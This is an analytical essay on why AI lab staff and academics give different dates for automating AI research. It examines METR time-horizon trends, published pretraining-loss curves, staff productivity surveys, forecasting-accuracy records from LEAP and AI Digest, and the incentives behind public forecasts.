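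They also don't settle what caused the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that Anthropic started using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at large scale later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have helped much, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this explanation, each company sped up once, which doesn't imply that it will speed up again. If AI assistance is the cause, better models should speed up research further, and AI research would be automated much sooner. Anthropic's staff have more data on this than anyone else, but they did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

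### Why a decade needs a further disagreement

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months instead of every seven, each doubling takes three months less. For that difference to produce a ten-year gap between the forecasts of lab staff and academics, the milestone they are forecasting would have to be 40 doublings away. Starting from 16-hour tasks, 40 doublings would mean AI could complete tasks that take one person about nine billion working years, and nobody thinks AI has to do that before it can replace a researcher.

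Academics who expect automation to take decades must therefore disagree about something else. They may think the trend will stop, or that an AI system could complete year-long software projects and still be unable to do research. METR gives some support to the second view. Its human testers are more like new hires than experienced staff, its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most tasks have clear goals that a computer can check. METR says even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs.

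Private data can also point to later dates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Those gaps equal a little over five doublings, or about 20 months at the faster rate. Choosing between benchmark tasks and real work therefore changes the date by more than three times as much as a six-month head start does. The difference would be larger if real-work horizons are growing more slowly, as Naam argues they did at OpenAI between June and October.

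### Surveys of lab staff

Anthropic has asked some of its staff whether a model could replace a junior researcher, which is about as close as any company has come to publishing its employees' views on research automation. It used the survey in its February 2026 Risk Report to help argue that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

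A small sample can miss a sizable minority even when everyone in it agrees. If 15 randomly chosen employees all said a model couldn't replace a junior researcher, as many as 18% of the staff might still think it could, because a sample of 15 would miss a minority of that size about 5% of the time (0.82¹⁵). The staff who answer such surveys also may not be a random sample.

The survey also asked about an existing model, Opus 4.6, so the answers don't predict when AI research will be automated. The same question could still be a good way to compare lab staff with academics who use Opus 4.6, since the model is publicly available. If the two groups disagreed about whether it could replace a junior researcher, access to a secret model couldn't be the reason.

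Staff have also estimated how much AI speeds up their own work. *wunan's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) in which heavy users reported a median speed-up of 2 times and a mean of more than 3. By October 2026, staff said in informal polls on the company's Slack that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

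Even if staff really are 12 times faster, the company may not be. Suppose a share *s* of the time needed to improve a model goes on work that AI speeds up 12 times, and the rest goes on things that AI doesn't affect, such as waiting for training runs. The overall pace is then

1 ÷ [(1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ 12].

METR's estimates imply that AI alone has raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.8 times its old level (80% of the increase from 1 to 2). Both figures can be true if staff's own work takes up about 48% of the time, the value of *s* at which the formula gives 1.8. Even if that work became infinitely fast, the pace would rise only to about 1.9 times its old level. To predict when AI research will be automated, an outsider also needs to know what happens to the other 52%, which a survey of personal productivity doesn't cover.

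### The record of pretraining loss

OpenAI published a more objective record on 22 November 2026. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. The loss measures how badly it does. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, the loss over *N* tokens is

−(1 ÷ *N*) × Σ log *pᵢ*,

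and a lower number means better predictions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, says the company hesitated because the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where it stood, but decided that shared safety measures were more urgent.

The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. This means that the typical chance a model gave to the correct next token rose, in relative terms, by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. OpenAI's staff could have watched this happen for up to nine months before outsiders saw the figures.

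The record is most useful against the claim that pre-training has stopped improving. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed it as rare evidence from a closed lab. An academic who gave a late date because they thought pre-training had stopped improving should now give an earlier one.

Loss is a much weaker guide to research automation. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, although AI became far better at programming and mathematics in between. Most of that improvement came from later stages of training. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Someone tracking only loss would have missed most of the progress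 that made AI useful to researchers.

The sudden change in 2026 may also have an ordinary cause. gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had publicly described a model from around March 2026 in much the same way, so attentive outsiders had a clue months before the company released its figures. If gw is right, the fast decline is partly catch-up and won't last. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

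Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. Until someone resolves the mismatch, outsiders can't use the loss to predict when AI research will be automated, and OpenAI's staff may not be able to either.

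Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Now that two companies' curves are public, academics could forecast again, and a researcher could check whether their forecasts had moved closer to those of lab staff.

### Checking the companies' evidence

Sceptics can object that most of this evidence comes from companies with a financial interest in what it shows. A company chooses which figures to publish and when, its employees report their own productivity, and outsiders can't inspect the raw data. METR's access to Anthropic only partly solves the problem. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up. METR acknowledged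 that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

The objection is a good reason to discount individual figures, but it doesn't establish that they are too high. In August, as Brinsa describes, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research much faster but had not doubled its speed. In the confidential version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Readers of the public version were therefore more likely to underestimate the speed-up than to overestimate it.

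Outsiders can also measure some things themselves. METR runs its time-horizon tests on public models, and its *Notes* describe other checks, such as tracking the rate of discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and cybersecurity. In one check, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed a standard automated test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

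Outsiders can sometimes roughly estimate what a company hasn't published from the figures it has. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that this implies individual researchers are more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree. If coding had taken half of researchers' time, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only have doubled output. An eightfold rise means either the other work didn't strictly limit output or much of the extra code was worth less.

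None of these checks covers the private evidence that might do most to narrow a long gap. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from speeding up further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Academics who expect a long wait often cite such limits, particularly the difficulty of choosing what to study. When METR tested AI models' judgement by having them design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. If a company has records of AI choosing research directions well, publishing them would probably change more academics' minds than publishing more benchmark scores.

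## Forecasting method and the record of accuracy

A difference in method can explain a gap of ten years or more between two forecasts, which private information can't easily do. Two people who share a definition and have read the same public data may still give very different dates if one extends recent trends and the other starts from the problems that remain. Most of the groups whose forecasts can now be checked underestimated AI's progress on tests. No published accuracy score compares lab staff with academics.

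### Trends, obstacles and base rates

Trend extension means measuring how fast something has changed and assuming that the change will continue. LEAP's question about driverless taxis provides a simple example. The organisers estimated that these taxis provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster, told the Forecasting Research Institute that he expected the share to double every year, which gave him 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030.

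The median expert predicted a share of about 7% in 2027 and 20% in 2030. On that forecast, it would triple every year until 2027 and then grow by about 40% a year. Mayland expected a slower start because companies have to deal with regulators city by city. Even people who extend the same trend have to choose a growth rate and decide when it will change.

Other forecasters start with what AI still can't do and estimate how long that will take to fix. Some LEAP panellists gave low forecasts for driverless taxis because companies had to adapt the technology to each region, "down to individual intersections", and had little experience of snow and ice.

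A base rate is how often similar things have happened before. When LEAP asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, many panellists with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. If solutions arrive at a constant average rate of *r* a year, the chance of at least one within *t* years is

1 − e^(−*rt*).

With one solution every 25 years, *r* is 0.04. Mayland thought this rate was too high, because the problems were about 100 years old on average when he looked at them. Seven problems open for 100 years each, with one solved, give a rate of one solution per 700 problem-years. At that rate, one of the remaining six would be solved about every 117 years. The table compares the two base rates with the actual forecasts.

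| Forecast | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution every 25 years | 9% | 19% | 46% |
| One solution every 117 years | 2% | 4% | 12% |
| Median LEAP expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Mayland | 2% | 40% | 80% |

The higher base rate almost reproduces the median expert's first two answers, although the experts may have reached them in another way. The lower one, drawn from the same history, gives chances about a quarter as large. Someone who starts from base rates therefore has to judge which history is relevant, just as someone who extends a trend has to choose the trend.

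### The same evidence in LEAP's written explanations

Mayland's 40% for 2030 depended mainly on a statement by Demis Hassabis. In January 2025, Hassabis said that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem and might do it within a year or 18 months. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid motion.

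Panellists with high forecasts often cited this statement, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Those with low forecasts mostly didn't mention it or dismissed it as company publicity. One of them instead cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about the problems.

Panellists also drew opposite conclusions from the same test results. Some saw AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad as part of a trend that would lead to AI solving the Millennium problems. A mathematician on the panel replied that a gifted teenager can solve an olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Several panellists thought that language models could never produce the new concepts required and that researchers would need a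 different design.

Experts disagreed in similar ways on the question about slow, moderate and rapid progress. One thought that the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release gave no reason to expect rapid progress over the next five. Another called the last three years of progress "qualitatively immense" and thought that five more could produce highly autonomous systems. A third extrapolated METR's time horizons and expected AI to do weeks or months of work by the late 2020s.

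Murphy and colleagues sorted the explanations by whether the forecast was high or low, not by the forecaster's employer. Their analysis shows that method and forecast are related, but it doesn't show that either is related to working at a lab. It therefore doesn't establish whether lab staff tend to extend trends while academics look for obstacles.

The direction of causation is also unclear, because people may choose the argument that supports a date they already find plausible. If so, teaching everyone to start from the same trend would change their explanations more than their forecasts.

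### From a benchmark score to a researcher's job

To forecast from test scores when AI will do a researcher's job, a forecaster has to estimate both when AI will reach a certain score and how much later it will do the job. If two people both expect that score in 2028, but one adds a year and the other adds 15, they will give 2029 and 2043.

Epoch AI describes trust in benchmarks as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who trusted them much less as a guide to human-level AI. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to a surge in AI's abilities. When he described the disagreement on social media, his median date for AGI was around 2031. Erdil, a co-founder of the AI startup Mechanize, had argued publicly for a wait of several decades, so in this case the forecaster from industry expected AGI later.

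AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) shows how trend-based forecasts use test results to predict when AI will be able to do a job. One of its methods extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizons to predict when AI will become a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecast treats that as the point when AI progress speeds up substantially. Lifland revised the model in May 2025 after feedback, and his dates became moderately later.

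The result depends partly on whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. At a constant pace, ten doublings take 40 months. If each one takes 10% less time than the last, they take

4 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 26 months.

The two assumptions differ by more than a year after ten doublings, but by less than two weeks after two doublings. Early test results would barely distinguish them, especially when the measurements are noisy.

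Doubts like Erdil's concern a different part of the argument. Epoch AI notes that the machine-learning tasks in RE-Bench give quick, clear feedback and rarely require managing several jobs at once. Real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and much messier goals. By the end of 2025, the best AI score on RE-Bench was 1.13, where 1 is a standard set by human experts, although that test used only five of the seven tasks. A year later, people at OpenAI were still choosing the research priorities.

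This is good evidence that AI doing better than people on research tasks is not enough to automate research, but weaker evidence about how long the remaining steps will take. A trend-based forecaster can reply that RE-Bench tasks are short and that the important change will come when AI can handle projects lasting months.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, explains why new benchmark scores often fail to settle the argument. If two views of AI are competing, the odds between them change by

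new odds = old odds × (chance of the result on view A ÷ chance of the result on view B).

A result can help an observer judge between Lifland's view and Erdil's only if people with those views expected it to different degrees. If someone with Lifland's view and someone with Erdil's both gave next year's score an 80% chance, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observer learns nothing about who is right. If the person with Erdil's view had given it only a 40% chance, the odds would double in favour of Lifland's view.

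Erdil used to argue for timelines of decades, but his dates are now earlier. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Full automation may well include much more than AI research, so 2040 is not necessarily his date for automating AI research.

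### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

LEAP's median expert badly underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competition programming problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced it, reports that the best model solved none of the hard problems without external tools. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected the best score on those problems to be 14% in 2026. GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030.

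The test had only 15 problems, so luck could have helped. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time. The question also counts the best score by any model, which makes a lucky high score more likely. The experts were probably too pessimistic, but the result doesn't establish that AI had made five years of progress in a few weeks.

Some panellists expected much more, including the quarter of superforecasters who forecast at least 60% by the end of 2030. The institute plans to identify the people who were most accurate on questions like this and see what else they believe. Those beliefs should be more informative than the median forecast.

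The time-horizon forecasts for the end of 2026 are also nearly settled. In spring 2026, LEAP asked what the longest time horizon at 80% success would be by then. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

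The medians almost exactly match a simple trend. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, as METR originally estimated, it would have grown from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of December. Doubling every four months would have brought it to 6.4 hours. Panellists may have used other methods, but anyone who extended the trend had to choose between the long-run pace and the faster recent one.

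After the Mythos result, the horizon needed to grow by only 18 minutes to match the median expert's forecast. That would take about two weeks if the horizon doubled every four months and four weeks if it doubled every seven. The forecast will therefore almost certainly prove too low unless the way the horizon is measured changes.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that time horizon estimates have become more sensitive to analysis choices as fewer test tasks remain that AI can't do. Correcting one mistake reduced recent models' horizons at a 50% success rate by up to 20%. A 20% cut would have lowered the Mythos preview's horizon from 3.1 hours to 2.5.

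### The Millennium Prize forecasts

AI helped to solve two Millennium problems in the autumn of 2026. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which came out by 10 September. OpenAI's paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude, followed on 20 November.

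Hassabis's statement was a better guide than the Clay president's because Hassabis named roughly the right date, though a rival company solved the problem. One good forecast doesn't make lab leaders reliable in general. Another LEAP panellist had called Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code in the United States a dud, and a third cited Elon Musk's repeated promises about self-driving cars.

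The results also count against the panellists who thought language models could never do this kind of mathematics. Claude is a language model, although Alpöge guided its work. Forecasters who extended the trend in mathematics results did better here than those who relied on the supposed limits of language models or on the 25-year record.

Even people with access to the strongest models didn't clearly foresee the proof. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased Claude model had improved a bound on a question closely related to the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Alpöge had reviewed that result himself. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company as saying it did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof. The company was describing only those techniques and did not predict that a proof was far away, but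 an outsider would hardly have expected one within four months.

LEAP's 2027 forecast will still resolve as "no" if the Clay institute doesn't credibly report a solution. It remains unclear whether a public statement is enough or the full prize conditions apply.

Under the full conditions, "yes" is impossible by the end of 2027. The two-year wait begins only with publication in a qualifying outlet, as MathWorld explains. It may not have started yet, because Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code with no paper to explain them, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

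The choice of interpretation could reverse the ranking of forecasters. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so lower scores are better. If the answer is "yes", the median expert's forecast of 10% scores 0.81 and Mayland's 2% scores 0.96. If it is "no", they score 0.01 and 0.0004, and Mayland would rank higher for having read the prize rules carefully, even though AI had solved the problems by then.

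The 2030 forecast is a fairer test of what people expected from AI, because it leaves time for the two-year wait. The median expert gave 20%, so a "yes" would produce a score of 0.64, compared with 0.36 for Mayland. But a "yes" by 2030 isn't certain under the strict interpretation, because the institute took seven years after publication to announce that the solution to the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved before AI, met its conditions.

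All the expert groups gave similar probabilities, so industry professionals and computer scientists will get similar scores whatever happens and however it is interpreted. The result may show that LEAP's experts as a whole were too cautious about AI in mathematics, but it can't show that one group had a better method.

### Forecasts from 2022 and 2025

A longer record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, before ChatGPT. A small group of experts and about 80 superforecasters predicted AI's progress. Murphy and colleagues report that the experts were more optimistic about AI, but that both groups significantly underestimated how much it would progress by 2025.

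The underestimates were on three tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). If both groups forecast too low and the experts forecast higher, the experts were probably closer to the truth. The superforecasters had an excellent record in forecasting geopolitics but evidently still made the same mistake. By spring 2026, however, superforecasters gave an earlier median date than experts for eight-hour software tasks, so they aren't always the more cautious group.

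AI Digest recruited the 421 forecasters in its 2025 survey mainly through social media and its newsletter, and they already expected fast progress. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. They forecast several results for the end of 2025. The starting values in the table include o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

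| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

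The forecasters were roughly right about most of the tests but underestimated revenue by nearly half. Epoch AI found that many of them had assumed revenue would keep growing two to three times a year. Their starting figure was partly out of date, but even tripling a corrected figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew 4.8 times. Extending a trend produces forecasts that are too low when growth speeds up. It can also produce forecasts that are too high near a ceiling, which may be why people overestimated SWE-bench scores.

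The survey also asked people for ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench contained it, which means people were slightly underconfident, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did. Forecasters who can judge their uncertainty about test results may therefore be overconfident about AI's effects outside tests.

People with short and long timelines scored about equally well on the five tests. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 averaged −0.014, and those who expected it later averaged 0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A difference at least that large would arise by chance 39% of the time.

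This result is less surprising than it sounds, since "long" meant any date after 2030 and very few participants expected to wait beyond 2040. A professor who expects to wait until 2070 might have done much worse, or just as well if the professor doubted only that progress on benchmarks would carry over to jobs, but the survey doesn't provide enough evidence to tell which.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest human-level AI is on track for 2030. But people who gave later dates forecast the benchmarks just as accurately, so the same reasoning would support their dates.

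Some forecasters who expected fast progress did very well. Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project came 10th and 16th out of 413. Their colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, came 41st overall and eighth among the 138 who answered before o3. All three scored worst on tests where they had overestimated progress. A sceptic could object that Lifland, another colleague, chose the scoring method and judged the outcomes, although he kept his own name off the leaderboard.

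Accuracy also depended on when people answered. Before OpenAI announced o3, the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the eventual result, and afterwards it was about 10% above. An OpenAI employee who knew about o3 a few weeks early could have looked like a much better forecaster without having a better method.

### A change of mind after public results

Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh Patel's former view that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. The survey's results on tests fit that view, but its revenue figures suggest that AI was becoming useful faster than either camp expected.

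Patel shortened his AI forecasts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026. Earlier that year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

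Patel is neither lab staff nor an academic, and the mathematics was public, so his case shows that an outsider can move close to lab leaders' dates without private data. He wrote a week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Erdil gave his median of 2040 a week after it. Their milestones differ, but the contrast suggests that people can still disagree about what comes next even after a historic public result.

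Their disagreement is partly about whether mathematics resembles AI research. A computer can check every step of a proof, so a model can try many approaches until one passes. A research team often has to choose between projects before anyone can tell which will succeed, and testing them may take months of computing. Patel's update is reasonable if skill at proofs carries over to choosing projects, but too large if progress depends on having an automatic checker.

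### What a score for lab staff and academics would need

The published scores compare experts to superforecasters, or people with short timelines to people with somewhat longer ones. They give some support to extending trends to forecast test results a year or so ahead, and a reason not to base forecasts on what AI has never done before. Nobody has published separate scores for lab staff and academics, so the existing scores don't show that lab staff forecast better.

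The institute could start comparing the two groups' accuracy when LEAP's time-horizon question closes at the end of 2026. If the lab employees gave much higher forecasts than the computer scientists, they will probably score better. But Anthropic's staff may have known how good Mythos was before METR published its result, so a better score could reflect inside information as well as forecasting method. The institute could separate these effects by comparing only the answers people gave after 8 May, but three days of answers from so small a group would prove very little.

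Adding more questions of the same kind would help only a little. If AI has an unusually good year, people who gave high forecasts may beat everyone else on ten different tests, mostly because of that one year. The groups would need to forecast several years, including some in which AI progressed more slowly than one group expected.

Lab staff and academics would also need to forecast AI's actual work in research, because people who agree about tests can still disagree about that work. OpenAI has published figures about its agents' work, and both groups could predict those figures for the following year. The fairest comparison would use lab staff from other companies, since OpenAI's own staff can see the figures early and influence them.

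## Incentives, selection and professional culture

Incentives probably explain some of the distance between lab leaders' public dates and experts' forecasts. There is much less evidence that incentives distort what lab staff say in confidence, or that they affect companies more than universities. Two people who share a definition, data and a forecasting method could still give different dates because one is raising money and the other is seeking tenure.

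### Three mechanisms

Three mechanisms could link a person's employer to their forecast.

- Misreporting means giving a date other than the one you believe, because it suits your employer, your investors or your reputation.
- Motivated belief means sincerely coming to believe what suits your position. An engineer whose shares will soar if AI automates research soon may find the arguments for an early date more convincing than they are.
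- Selection means joining an institution because of what you already believed. Someone who expects AI to transform the world by 2030 has a strong reason to leave a university for a lab.

| Mechanism | Public statements | Confidential forecasts | People who change employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting | Lean towards the date that suits the speaker | Show what the speaker really believes | Public dates change with the job, confidential ones don't |
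| Motivated belief | Lean towards the date that suits the speaker | Lean the same way | Both kinds of forecast drift after the move |
| Selection | Differ between institutions | Differ by about as much | Forecasts were already unusual before the move and barely change |

Private information is easy to confuse with motivated belief, because either would lead someone to forecast an earlier date for the automation of AI research after joining a lab. After leaving, they would keep that date for a while if it came from something they had learned, but should gradually abandon it if it came from their salary and shares.

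There is little evidence about people who change employers. The four former frontier-company researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues had mixed views about whether there is a clear path to automated research, while current staff mostly thought there was. Motivated belief could explain this difference, but so could selection, if people who lose confidence in fast progress are more likely to leave. LEAP could test this better because it surveys the same people for three years, and some of them will change jobs.

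### Public dates and confidential forecasts

Lab leaders were publicly predicting that human-level or superhuman AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029. LEAP's industry members, answering confidentially at the time, gave forecasts that did not differ systematically from those of other experts. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compare the leaders' claims directly with LEAP's questions, but the contrast is large on some subjects, such as jobs. In August 2025 a social media user predicted that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, and Elon Musk replied that this was about right. The median LEAP expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between the start of 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued.

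Incentives may shape leaders' public statements. Leaders and industry panellists both work in AI, and many of them would gain from its success. But leaders speak under their own names to investors, customers and possible recruits, while the Forecasting Research Institute publishes LEAP's results by group, quotes panellists without naming them and offers prizes for accuracy. If people in the industry give very early dates only when they are addressing investors, customers and recruits, the audience is a likely cause.

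However, the leaders may simply know more, because they see results from every team in the company and know what it plans to build next. LEAP may also miss some of what insiders know, since several panellists skip questions they have inside information about. Their forecasts on those questions might have been the most informative.

The comparison is also between different people, because few of LEAP's industry members work at frontier labs. The typical member may sincerely disagree with the head of such a company. Selection could make that disagreement large, since people who found AI companies are probably unusually confident about AI. Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the leaders who now warn about AI gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. If so, the companies can't have caused their original belief that AI is dangerous. But warning about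 danger is different from predicting when AI research will be automated, and leaders can still exaggerate a belief they sincerely hold.

A better test would compare each leader's public date with a confidential forecast from the same person, but nobody has published such a comparison. For staff, the interviews are a rough substitute. Field and colleagues kept their participants anonymous, which gave them much less reason to promote an employer, and the company researchers still mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research. This is evidence against misreporting as the main explanation of staff's views, but not against motivated belief or selection, since both produce sincere answers.

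### The costs of being wrong in public

Academics have incentives too. Interviewees described a culture that rewards criticism and makes talk of an intelligence explosion embarrassing, and one company researcher said that people in universities worried about losing funding if they discussed it. A professor who wrongly predicts automated research by 2030 may look credulous for years, while wrongly predicting 2050 is a mistake most colleagues would share.

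Unequal costs like these can create a large public gap between people who believe exactly the same thing. Suppose that each year by which a forecast turns out too early costs the speaker *a* in embarrassment, and each year by which it turns out too late costs *b*. The least costly date to announce is the one by which the speaker thinks the event has a probability of

*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

of having happened. If the two costs are equal, that is the median.

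Suppose a professor and a lab leader both think that AI research has a 25% chance of being automated by 2031, a 50% chance by 2036 and a 75% chance by 2045. If naming too early a date is three times as bad for the professor as naming too late a date, the professor should say 2045. If naming too late a date is three times as bad for the leader, perhaps because investors and recruits would go elsewhere, the leader should say 2031. Their public dates would be 14 years apart, but they would give the same median in a confidential survey.

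Computer scientists and industry professionals gave similar forecasts in LEAP, which fits this explanation, but nobody has recorded what the same computer scientists say in public. Some academic scepticism also seems sincere. In LEAP's February 2026 survey, computer scientists gave rapid progress a lower probability than AI experts did, even though colleagues could not see their individual answers.

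Academics' motives can favour either early or late dates. Someone whose skills and research programme would lose their value if AI took over research has a reason to doubt that it will, while someone who wants a grant for AI safety or a job at a lab has a reason to say it will happen soon. Predicting early automation may also be less damaging to an academic's reputation than it used to be. Field notes that ICLR, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, hosted a workshop on recursive self-improvement in 2026.

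A company's interest in a claim is a good reason to check it, but assuming the claim is false for that reason can also lead to mistakes. One LEAP panellist thought AI was a long way from solving a Millennium Prize Problem "notwithstanding bullish predictions from corporate spokespeople with vested interests". By late November 2026, AI had helped to solve two of these problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis.

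### The employees' letter

Some critics think companies talk about imminent, dangerous AI mainly to promote themselves. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) describes existential risk as Anthropic's marketing department. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slowdown.

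A letter from July 2026 offers a partial test. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the day it came out, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later had more than 1,200. They included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but most were not lab leaders.

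The signatories asked for a way to slow the work that pays them, and a slowdown could reduce the value of any shares they own, so the letter is hard to explain as a sales pitch alone. Many added personal comments. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, wrote that the recent pace of progress had been a shock even after three years of evaluating AI's capabilities. People who have left AI labs describe similar beliefs. Trent reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity by about 2030.

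But Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees of those two companies therefore took little risk by signing. Signatures from Google and Meta employees may be more informative, since Stan names only Anthropic and OpenAI as official supporters.

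The companies might also gain from what the letter requests. Large companies could afford to comply with safety rules that smaller rivals couldn't, and an agreed slowdown might protect the lead of whichever company was ahead when it began. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, lists regulatory capture among the criticisms that followed the letter. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) uses the term for cases in which an industry co-opts regulation to put private welfare ahead of public welfare.

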